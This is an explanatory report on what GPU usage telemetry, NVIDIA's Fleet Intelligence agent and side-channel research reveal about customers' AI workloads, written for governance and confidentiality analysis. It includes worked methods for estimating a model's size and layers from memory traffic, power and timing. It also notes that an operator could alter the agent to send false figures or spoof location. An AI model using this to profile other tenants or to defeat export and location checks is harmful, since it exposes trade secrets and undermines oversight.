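# What on-chip usage telemetry exposes about customers' AI workloads

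## What does an AI chip record about its own work, and who can read it?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), and the American company NVIDIA sells most of these. Many AI companies rent accelerators from a cloud provider, and the industry calls these customers tenants.

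An AI accelerator has registers, called performance counters, that count events such as busy cycles, bytes moved or operations of one type. Readings like these become telemetry when the chip or its host computer collects them and sends them elsewhere. Engineers rely on telemetry to find idle or failing hardware. Several proposals for governing AI would also use similar records as evidence that whoever runs the chip is following a rule. But the readings describe a customer's work, and AI companies guard the details of that work closely.

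### The parts of an accelerator and what each one counts

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as essentially a set of compute cores that specialize in matrix multiplication, with fast memory next to them. NVIDIA calls the cores streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Each SM contains general arithmetic units and tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. On the H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, the tensor cores can do about 30 times as much arithmetic as the general units, according to *GPUs for LLMs*. The tensor cores can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the memory delivers about 3.4 trillion bytes a second.

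A GPU has two kinds of external link, NVLink to other GPUs and PCIe to the host computer. The GPU receives work as kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel's threads run in groups of 32 called warps.

NVIDIA's tool for watching large numbers of GPUs is the Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM. Its main activity readings, as NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines them, are these:

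| Part of the chip | Reading | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| SMs | Share of time with at least one warp active, averaged over all SMs | A warp that is only waiting for memory counts as active |
| Tensor cores | Share of cycles in which they were busy | One figure for the whole chip |
| General arithmetic units | Separate shares for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit work | The 32-bit figure includes integer work |
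| Memory | Share of cycles with data going in or out | About 0.8 is the practical maximum |
| NVLink | Bytes per second in each direction | Leaves out protocol headers |
| PCIe | Bytes per second in each direction | Includes protocol headers |

Even these few metrics can distinguish one kind of work from another. When NVIDIA ran a test program that only multiplied matrices on an A100, the H100's predecessor, tensor activity settled at about 0.93 and memory activity read zero.

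### One training step and one generated token

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by adjusting them over many thousands of steps. At the start of each step, the host sends a batch of data across PCIe. In the forward pass, kernels multiply that data by the parameters, one layer at a time. Tensor activity is high, and intermediate results called activations accumulate in memory. The backward pass then computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the direction in which to change it. *First steps training on one GPU* shows that gradients build up in memory during this pass while the stored activations clear. Finally, a part of the program called the optimizer updates the parameters.

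A large run spreads this work over thousands of GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds its own copy of the model, and the GPUs sum their gradients at the end of each step, as Narayanan explains in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*. This kind of group exchange is called a collective communication, and it makes the link counters rise once per step. Bigger models must also be split across GPUs, either within layers (tensor parallelism) or between them (pipeline parallelism). A run's parallelism configuration is the full scheme for dividing it among chips.

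Inference is the use of a finished model. A language model writes one token, roughly a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip reads every parameter of an ordinary model from memory and does two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with a single user its memory runs at full speed while its tensor cores are almost idle.

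Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each parameter it fetches. According to *GPUs for LLMs*, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 295 tokens per chip. Training processes far more tokens than that at once. High tensor activity with regular bursts of traffic between chips therefore suggests training, and heavy memory traffic with little tensor activity suggests text generation. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes an academic cluster's dashboard that classifies workloads from such readings.

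The usage patterns of training and inference overlap, though. Reading a long prompt is inference, but it loads the tensor cores much as training does. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and then learns from scores on it, mixes both patterns in a single run.

### Three levels of detail

The coarsest records are health readings. DCGM takes a reading once a second by default and at most ten times a second, and its activity figures are averages over the interval. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists identity fields, including the driver version, a process name and the device's serial number, alongside the activity fields.

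Averaging removes a lot of detail. A tensor reading of 0.2 might mean that a fifth of the SMs were at full load throughout, or that all of them were at full load for a fifth of the time. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters fills 16 billion bytes, which an H100 needs about 4.7 milliseconds to read. Serving one user, the chip can therefore produce at most about 210 tokens a second, and a one-second reading blends all of them into one number. If the model has 32 layers, each layer lasts about a seventh of a millisecond, which is far too short for any health reading to pick out.

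Per-kernel profiling counters record a chip's work in detail. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for developers, inserts itself into the running application and collects measurements for each kernel launch. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* says the tool can gather the mix of instructions, the size of the launch, the load on each arithmetic unit, and memory and NVLink traffic. The chip can collect only a limited number of counters at once, so the tool may run the same kernel several times, restoring memory in between, which would be impractical on a months-long training run. But this overhead does little to protect customers from being profiled, because it comes mostly from the repeated runs and from software that modifies the kernels. NVIDIA describes the overhead of the hardware counters themselves as very low, so a chip could probably log a few counters per kernel without slowing the workload much.

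Full traces and memory snapshots record individual events in order. PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building models, can log every allocation and release of GPU memory made through it. Each entry gives the size and the file, line and function that requested the memory, and one option maps entries back to the model's original source code. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) reports a delay of about two microseconds per entry, low enough to consider for production jobs. The customer's own program produces this log, which contains sizes and code locations but not the values stored in memory.

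Some verification proposals use "snapshot" in a stronger sense. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a secure processor that would save the contents of a chip's memory, which during training include the model's parameters.

The name of a reading is a poor guide to how much it leaks, because the same measurement reveals more when it is recorded in finer detail. If a gigabyte is sent over NVLink within one second, a once-per-second reading shows one gigabyte per second, whether the data went in a single burst or a steady stream. Recording the same traffic every millisecond reveals the timing of the training steps, and recording it per kernel links each transfer to a particular piece of the computation.

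### What a customer would want to hide

- The parameter count, which indicates how large and how costly a model is.
- The layer layout: how many layers there are, how wide, and of what type. This includes whether the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the sub-networks.
- The number formats. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers saves money, and doing it without hurting the model takes skill.
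- The parallelism configuration, which a company may have spent months tuning.
- Custom kernels, the code that a company's own engineers wrote to run faster than the standard libraries.
- The data mix, meaning the proportions of code, prose, images and so on in the training data.
- The run schedule: when a run started, how often it crashed, when it ended.

Of these, the run schedule is the most exposed, since a busy-or-idle reading every few minutes reveals most of it. The data mix is the least exposed, because counters total bytes without recording what the bytes represent. Any inference about content has to be indirect.

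### Who can read what

The tenant has the fullest access. In pass-through, the cloud provider assigns whole GPUs to the tenant's virtual machine, and only the driver inside that machine operates them. An administrator there can read every counter, but by default ordinary users can't. NVIDIA restricted the counters to administrators in November 2018 in response to *Rendered Insecure*, a paper on side-channel attacks against GPUs. NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains how to lift the restriction. Newer drivers offer separate permissions for profiling one's own program, profiling the whole device and tracing the hardware. Crusoe is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. Its guide *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users* shows the same default on a Crusoe H100 and explains how a tenant can change it.

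The cloud operator can read some telemetry without going through the tenant's machine. Servers normally carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists GPU inventory, temperature and performance counters among the data technicians can access through it. The operator also owns the power supply and the network switches and can meter both. For more detailed readings, it may offer software for the tenant to install. The monitoring agent described in Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* collects SM, PCIe and NVLink metrics.

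Confidential computing blocks much of this access. It uses hardware isolation and encryption to hide a workload from the machine's operator. In this mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur write, someone could use them to infer what the device is doing. The management controller keeps only anonymous readings of the card's health.

NVIDIA receives readings when somebody installs software or signs a contract. It sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, whose agent streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. TechSpot describes that agent as customer-managed. Cloud partners have less choice, because NVIDIA's *Telemetry Requirements* obliges them to deliver metrics and logs to DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's cloud business.

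Regulators do not receive chip telemetry by default. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to learn who held an AI chip after export or how the holder used it. A foreign government has no direct access either, but it may be able to pressure someone who does. The government of the country where a data center is located can pressure its operator. For a buyer outside the United States, the concern is that the US government could pressure NVIDIA.

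The last potential reader is a hostile co-tenant, a customer on shared hardware who wants to spy on a neighbor. NVIDIA lets operators divide one GPU into as many as seven parts. Under the default permissions, a co-tenant without administrator rights cannot read the counters and has to find an indirect signal.

### Why governments want usage records

Chip counts, hours and average activity would usually be enough to tell whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, the number of operations above which a rule applies. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to pass 10²⁶.

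Export rules provide another reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) highlights two developments from January 2026: a reopened path for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, and growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud. Customs papers can show where a chip went, but enforcing a rule on remote use requires evidence of who is using the chip, and perhaps for what.

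Verifying agreements between states would require the most information about chip use. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders check the register, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They doubt that readings such as power consumption could reliably classify workloads if a state were determined to cheat. Verification would therefore tend to need more detailed records, which expose more about the workloads.

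A governance-enabled accelerator is an AI chip with built-in functions for proving or enforcing compliance with a rule. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider chips that could report their location, the amount of compute used or the cluster's configuration, and chips that would stop working without a valid license. Some of these functions might need only new firmware or drivers. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that careless designs could widen government surveillance and expose trade secrets.

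Such schemes depend on attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its identity, software or activity, which an outsider can check. Current NVIDIA GPUs can already attest to their identity and firmware. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that a chip's user could prove claims about a training run, such as the amount of computation, without being secretly monitored or handing over sensitive data. Under some designs, the chip itself would check compliance with a rule and report only the result.

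### What attack research can prove about telemetry

Much of the evidence on leakage comes from research on side-channel attacks. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as its power draw or the delays it causes in shared memory, that reveals something about the computation without access to its data. An attacker has to covertly collect signals that telemetry would report directly, and usually gets them with more noise and without labels for device and time.

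That makes attack research relevant, but only when the attacker's data and the telemetry are equally detailed. If an attacker reconstructs a model's layers from a log of every memory access, the result applies to a regulator who receives such logs, but not to one who receives only a single average per second. If an attacker can reconstruct the layers from one average per second, anyone who receives the same readings as telemetry could too, probably with less effort.

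## What does Nvidia's monitoring service already collect from customers' chips?

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA service for monitoring large numbers of data-center GPUs. A customer installs a small program, the agent, on every server. The agent collects GPU data through DCGM, adds facts about the server and streams the result to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer sees it on a dashboard. In November 2026 NVIDIA said the service covered over 100,000 GPUs and would become compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The agent's code is open source, and NVIDIA has published a list of the fields it collects with a reason for each, so outsiders can check much of what the agent sends to NVIDIA.

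### From optional tool to condition of sale

NVIDIA built the service during a dispute over chip smuggling. By August 2025 some American policymakers wanted exported chips to contain kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. NVIDIA answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

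In December 2025 NVIDIA announced the monitoring service as opt-in software that would help keep GPUs running by catching power spikes, hot spots and failing parts. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) described another use, verifying where a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that NVIDIA had neither denied nor formally confirmed that the software could do this.

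Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the GPU rental companies Lambda and IREN. Even before November, the service may not have been entirely optional. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

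On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not specify the start date, the chip generations covered or what happens to a company that refuses. NVIDIA also gave no total for its installed base, so the 100,000 figure cannot be expressed as a share of it. At the time, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location verification for advanced chips.

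### The remote-access rule

A new US export rule had taken effect eleven days before that announcement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had held that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

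The new rule closes much of that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license, and one that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose ultimate parent is American.

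"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export rules calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format used. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

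So the need for a license depends on who is renting and how much computing power they get. It can also depend on the workload, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. A chip's serial number and location don't establish any of this. Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, and an official who doubted that a 1,000-GPU rental was running a recommender system would want evidence about the workload. Activity readings could provide some, although in its announcement, NVIDIA links Fleet Intelligence only to identity and location.

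### What the agent sends

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* splits the fields into machine metadata, which the agent collects once and then again after any change, and telemetry, which it collects repeatedly. The table groups the fields by subject and compares them with what a location check would need.

| Group | What the agent collects | Use in a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPU serial numbers and unique IDs, host name, public and private IP addresses, network-card addresses | Identifies the chip; the public IP address hints at the place |
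| Software | Versions of the driver, firmware and operating system; time of last boot | Firmware version helps show that nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Storage | Disk models and serial numbers, total and used space | None |
| GPU memory | Total, used, free and reserved | None |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles with the memory interface busy | None |
| Compute units | Share of cycles in which SMs had work, and how full they were | None |
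| Arithmetic by number format | Separate readings for several formats, on both the tensor cores and the general units | None |
| Links | Bytes in each direction over NVLink and PCIe | None |
| Power and health | Watts, total energy, clock speeds, temperatures, error counts | None |

The identity fields link the other readings to a particular machine. One ID persists across reboots, so a year of readings can be linked to the same server. Operators choose the host names, and a careless operator could include a customer's name in one. NVIDIA collects private IP addresses partly to group hosts on the same internal network. This helps with maintenance, but anyone who saw a thousand servers on one network become busy and idle together could also estimate the size and schedule of a training run.

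NVIDIA collects data on used disk space partly to understand a "workload footprint". Training programs regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, in case of a crash. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model holds at least 140 billion bytes if each parameter takes up two. If the program saved it to a server's own disk, the used space would jump by that amount. Many large runs save to shared storage or split checkpoints between servers, which would hide the jump or break it into smaller ones.

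The activity fields include all the readings that help separate training from text generation: tensor-core use, memory activity and traffic between chips. They also include SM occupancy, which is the number of warps present on an SM as a fraction of the maximum. Occupancy depends partly on how engineers wrote the kernels, since a kernel that needs a lot of on-chip storage per thread leaves room for fewer warps. A single average can't reveal the code, but a change in the average may show that the customer has switched kernels.

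The list has separate tensor-core readings for integer, half-precision and double-precision work. NVIDIA says the integer reading helps customers tune quantized inference, which means running models whose numbers are stored in fewer bits to save memory and time. The reading can therefore reveal something about a customer's choice of number format. NVIDIA says the energy counter helps identify which "workloads or tenants" use the most power. These are ordinary engineering purposes, but they show that NVIDIA expects the readings to describe customers' work as well as the health of the hardware.

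NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* includes protocol headers in the NVLink traffic figure, but the company's *Profiling* documentation excludes them. The discrepancy would matter to someone calculating the exact size of a transfer, but much less to someone watching for bursts of traffic.

Fleet Intelligence collects averages and totals for each GPU, some of them from the chip's profiling counters, but no traces, kernel names or measurements of individual kernels. The "kernel version" on the list refers to the operating system. The agent does not collect model weights, training data, prompts or outputs. The list also has no field for a tenant's name, a job number or the name of a running program, although DCGM itself offers a field for the program's name.

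### How to estimate a chip's location

The published list includes no location data except IP addresses, though it predates the November requirement. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" such as data centers or countries. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says customers assign servers to these zones themselves, so a chip's zone isn't evidence of where it is.

Nvidia checks the location of customers' chips using server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRound also describes timing checks between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the machine that sent it is at most 100 kilometers away. A customer trying to hide a machine's location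 can delay its replies but can't make them arrive sooner than the distance allows. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a machine there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

A timing check is best at showing that a machine is close to a trusted server. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, NVIDIA's feature indicates the country where a chip is running. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

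The check also has to establish that the reply came from the right chip. Without a signature, a decoy machine in Singapore could answer on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai. If the GPU has to sign each reply with a key that never leaves the chip, the decoy must forward the question to Shanghai and wait for the answer, which causes a detectable delay. NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent can monitor Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot verify their identity this way. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a permitted location even on newer chips.

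A location check needs a signed identity, some assurance about firmware and a few timed messages, but not tensor activity or memory readings. The software may already be able to send less. The agent's documentation, which NVIDIA (2026) publishes with its code, describes fine-grained control over which monitoring components are on. The agent also has an offline mode that writes readings to local files. NVIDIA has not announced whether a neocloud may meet the new requirement by sending fewer fields, which is probably the most important question about the requirement for customers who care about confidentiality.

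### How often, for how long and for whose eyes

The field list and user guide give no sampling interval. The guide describes the dashboard as near-real-time and says a new server may take one to five minutes to appear, but neither detail shows how often the agent takes a reading. Customers could check by inspecting the source code or having the agent write sample output locally. The interval matters because a reading every second could show individual steps of a slow training run, while a reading every few minutes would show little more than the run's schedule and average load.

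NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days by default, long enough to cover most entire training runs, and the customer can change that period. NVIDIA also plans to collect anonymous signals about faults from all users of the service to build models that predict failures. The user guide doesn't specify whether a customer's retention setting applies to those signals.

An administrator at the customer's company decides which team can use the dashboard. The guide does not cover which NVIDIA employees can open the readings or under what conditions. The November announcement mentions government access only for BIS audits, and Voltgrid News notes that it doesn't address sharing outside them. The wording suggests that customers would present the evidence themselves, perhaps as an inventory report, which they can already download. But NVIDIA is an American company and holds a copy, so the US government might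 be able to obtain the data without going through the customer.

Neither document mentions telling tenants about the agent. Whether a tenant would notice it depends on the type of rental. If the neocloud runs the servers and tenants only submit jobs, it can install the agent without involving them. If it passes whole GPUs through to a tenant's virtual machine, the agent would have to run inside that machine too, and the neocloud would need the tenant's cooperation or control over the machine's software. Under confidential computing, the GPU's performance counters are off, so many activity fields would presumably be empty.

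### Software on the host, not a lock in the chip

NVIDIA's monitoring agent is an ordinary Linux program that runs on the host computer, so *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) is misleading when it describes the tool as "hardware-level location tracking". The agent uses less than 1 percent of the host's processor, and it only reads data and can't change a GPU's settings. In its December 2025 announcement, NVIDIA stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The agent's design is consistent with that statement, since the chip transmits nothing to NVIDIA on its own, but a description of host software can't prove what the chip does or does not contain.

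On supported chips, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a hardware key. An NVIDIA server compares them with known-good values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or whenever the customer asks, and makes it hard to present a modified GPU as unmodified. NVIDIA doesn't describe any similar signature on the activity readings, which travel through software that the operator controls. An operator who wanted to hide a workload could stop the agent, though it would be easy to spot if a thousand servers stopped reporting. The operator could also alter the agent's open-source code to send plausible false figures, which might go unnoticed.

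The readings are therefore much better evidence about an honest neocloud, which would reveal its tenants' activity in full, than about a smuggler, who could falsify the data or never install the agent. NVIDIA can respond to cheating by refusing further sales, and it will keep sending people to customer sites to check that the chips are still there.

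## How much of a model's architecture can be read from memory traffic and timing?

Encrypting a chip's memory hides the numbers stored in it, but not how many bytes the chip reads and writes, or when. Those amounts depend on the number, type and size of the model's layers, so an observer who sees enough of the traffic can infer the architecture.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) groups side-channel attacks on AI models by whether they target the architecture, the parameter values (usually called weights) or the users' inputs. Researchers have recovered architectures from many kinds of signal, though mostly those of small models, and have found weights far harder to extract.

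### How traffic gives away the shape of a layer

To run a layer, a chip reads the layer's input and weights from memory and writes an output for the next layer. The layer's dimensions determine the sizes of all three. Most language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. In a textbook transformer layer of width d, the attention step, which lets tokens draw on one another, has four weight matrices with d² entries each. Two larger matrices have 4d² entries each, so the layer has 12d² weights. If a chip reads 403 million bytes of weights for one such layer, at two bytes per weight, the layer has about 201 million weights and d is 4,096.

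In 2018, researchers used this kind of reasoning in ReverseCNN, an attack on an accelerator for convolutional networks, which recognize images by sliding small filters across them. They assumed the attacker could feed images to the chip and see which memory addresses it used, but could not read the encrypted data.

The researchers first located the boundaries between layers. The chip writes each layer's results to memory and then reads them back as the next layer's input, so a read from a freshly written address shows that a new layer has begun. The weights are easy to distinguish from these results because the chip only reads weights during inference and never writes them. The researchers could then measure each layer's input, weights and output and list every shape that fitted the measurements.

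Often more than one layer shape fits the same memory traffic. Based on traffic alone, the third layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, could take in a 13-by-13 grid with 256 values at each point and use 3-by-3 filters, or take in a 26-by-26 grid with 64 values at each point and use 6-by-6 filters. Both shapes have 43,264 input values, 884,736 weights and 64,896 output values. They also need the same number of multiplications, so timing the layer wouldn't help much in telling them apart.

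Each layer's input must match the output of the layer before it, which narrows the options. For AlexNet, that left two options for the first layer, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth, or 24 complete networks in all. After training, the candidates' accuracy ranged from about 46 to 59 percent, so a thief could also discard the less accurate ones.

Repetition makes an architecture easier to infer. SqueezeNet, a later design, uses one type of module eight times. By assuming that all eight had the same shape, the researchers cut the list of candidate architectures to nine. Large language models repeat a layer design dozens of times, so an observer who works out one layer may have most of the architecture.

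### Reading layers from a GPU

ReverseCNN needed an almost complete record of memory traffic, which is harder to get from a GPU. On-chip caches absorb some of the reads, and software libraries may run the same type of layer with different kernels.

In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues treated the problem like speech recognition, which relies on both the sound of each word and the words around it. Their system identified each kernel from its running time, the bytes it read and wrote, and the order in which layers usually occur. They trained it on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known designs. Without the information about layer order, it misidentified about 30 percent of kernels on average, and over half in deeper networks.

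The system did not recover exact dimensions, so Hu and colleagues chose them at random from the sizes that fitted. The rough copy was still useful to an attacker. Images designed to fool it also fooled the original model 75.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 25.5 percent when the attacker didn't know the architecture.

Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who taps the memory bus, but in their tests they used the GPU's own performance counters as a stand-in. They therefore measured what someone could learn from per-kernel counters. Developers' profiling tools collect these counters, but NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not.

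Other early attacks relied on shared hardware. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) used activity in an ordinary processor's shared cache to narrow the possible architectures of one image network from more than 10³⁵ to 16. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Leaky DNN (2020) recovered layer dimensions and other details from the delays that occur when a shared GPU switches between programs.

An observer may not need to run software on the machine. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. A GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, and a sharp drop in the signal marks the end of each step. They inferred the type of layer and its size from the pattern within each step. Their method worked on networks with over 100 layers and on randomly generated designs. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026),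 in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, extended the range to six meters. They reported 97.6 percent accuracy in separating layers and 94.0 percent in estimating their settings on five high-end consumer GPUs.

These magnetic and radio attacks are good evidence that architecture leaks in general, because they reconstruct a network layer by layer instead of matching it to a list of known models. But they need a signal detailed enough to show where one layer ends and the next begins.

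### Power, heat and a short list of suspects

Power and temperature are much coarser signals, and Fleet Intelligence collects both. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these signals could identify transformers running on an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU. The study took about seven readings a second for two minutes while each model ran, and trained a classifier on them. Any user of the card could take these readings without administrator rights.

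The researchers first built nine transformers with between 6 and 48 layers and between 8 and 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. The classifier identified the number of heads every time and the number of layers at least 96 percent of the time. On eight public language models, it identified the right family, such as Google's T5, 89 percent of the time on average. Running other programs on the same GPU barely reduced accuracy.

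These scores overstate how well the classifier can read a model's architecture, because it only had to choose among models it was trained on. It was trained on 80 recordings of each model and tested on 20 more of each. A company's secret model would not be among the choices, so the classifier would have to assign it to the nearest known one. The classifier could also get the number of attention heads right without detecting them. If the model with 32 heads is bigger and draws more power than the others, recognizing the bigger model is enough to give the right number.

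*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed list of models. When programs take turns on a GPU, each runs for a short time slice whose length depends partly on what the program is doing. By measuring a neighbor's slices, the researchers could identify which of 20 image-recognition models it was training. They tested three consumer GPUs and reported an average F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of 94.4 percent.

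The table compares these results with a blind guess, which means always naming the most common answer.

| Test | Possible answers | Average score | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues: attention heads, custom models | 4 head counts | 100% | 44% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues: family, public language models | 4 families | 89% | 50% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues: family, public vision models | 4 families | 85% | 38% |
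| Kim and colleagues: model in training | 20 models | 94% | 5% |

The time-slice result is the most impressive of these, but it depends on what else is running. The score fell to about 86 percent with a constant number of other programs running, and to as low as 50 percent when that number differed between the classifier's training and the test. Changing the training images hardly mattered, which suggests that the pattern came from the architecture, not the data.

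Cloud operators can partition a GPU instead of time-slicing it. Each partition gets its own compute cores, memory and cache (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*). But the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card, so a tenant in one partition could still see the effects of a neighbor's work. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA, which replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as partitioned GPUs and confidential computing.

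The partitions also leak information. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found that certain memory operations in one partition slow down reads in another. Launching a kernel can trigger these operations, so a program in the other partition can detect the pattern of launches. This provides timing data for individual kernels, which is much closer to the data Hu and colleagues used than to a power reading.

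### Estimating a language model's size from bytes per step

For text generation, a useful quantity is the number of bytes that the chip reads in each step, where one step produces one new token for every user being served. Suppose an H100's memory activity reading is 0.8. Its memory can deliver about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it is moving about 2.68 trillion. If it completes 160 steps a second, each step involves:

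2.68 trillion ÷ 160 = 16.75 billion bytes

If all of that is parameters, the model has about 8.4 billion of them at 16 bits each, 16.8 billion at 8 bits, or 33.5 billion at 4 bits. The number format can't be determined from traffic alone, but other counters can help identify it.

The observer also needs the number of steps per second, which the health readings don't include. If the model runs a public chatbot, anyone can open an account and time how quickly tokens arrive. This gives the step rate if the server produces one token per user per step. But some services have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, in which case counting tokens would overstate the number of steps.

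**Cached context.** To avoid recomputing earlier parts of a conversation, the server stores intermediate results for every past token and rereads them at each step. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token uses about 131,000 bytes per token. Four users with 16,000 tokens of context each would account for about 8.4 billion bytes per step, half of the traffic in the example. The model would then have about 4.2 billion parameters at 16 bits, not 8.4 billion.

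An observer with many readings could partly correct for this, because the cache grows as conversations get longer while the parameters stay the same size. Traffic per step is lowest when there are few users with short conversations, so the lowest reading gives the best estimate of the parameters' size. Such moments may be rare on a busy server, but a year of records might include some.

When a server batches requests from 64 users, it reads the parameters once per step and produces 64 tokens. At 160 steps a second, it produces 10,240 tokens a second. An observer who divided the traffic by the total number of tokens would get about 262 million bytes per token and conclude that the model had 131 million parameters at 16 bits, which is 64 times too few. Timing the tokens sent to a single user avoids this mistake.

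In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip reads only the sub-networks, or experts, that the current tokens use at each step. Suppose each layer has 64 experts and sends every token to four of them at random. One token uses about 6 percent of the experts, a batch of 16 uses about 64 percent on average, and a batch of 64 uses over 98 percent. The same model can therefore appear many times larger on a busy server than on a quiet one.

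That change could reveal the design. Cached context adds roughly the same amount of traffic for each extra user with a similar conversation, while traffic from experts levels off once the batch uses nearly all of them. But the observer would need to know how many users the server was handling at each moment to see the difference.

Large models run on several chips at once. If eight chips split a model evenly and each reads 16.75 billion bytes per step, the model occupies 134 billion bytes, which is 67 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Traffic between the chips can help show how they divide the work.

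Even an exact parameter count doesn't give the number of layers. Under the textbook formula, 8.4 billion parameters could mean 24 layers with a width of about 5,400, 32 layers with a width of about 4,700, or 48 layers with a width of about 3,800. An observer can narrow the options by comparing the count with published models, since only a few have any particular size, but that works only if the customer is running one of them or something very similar.

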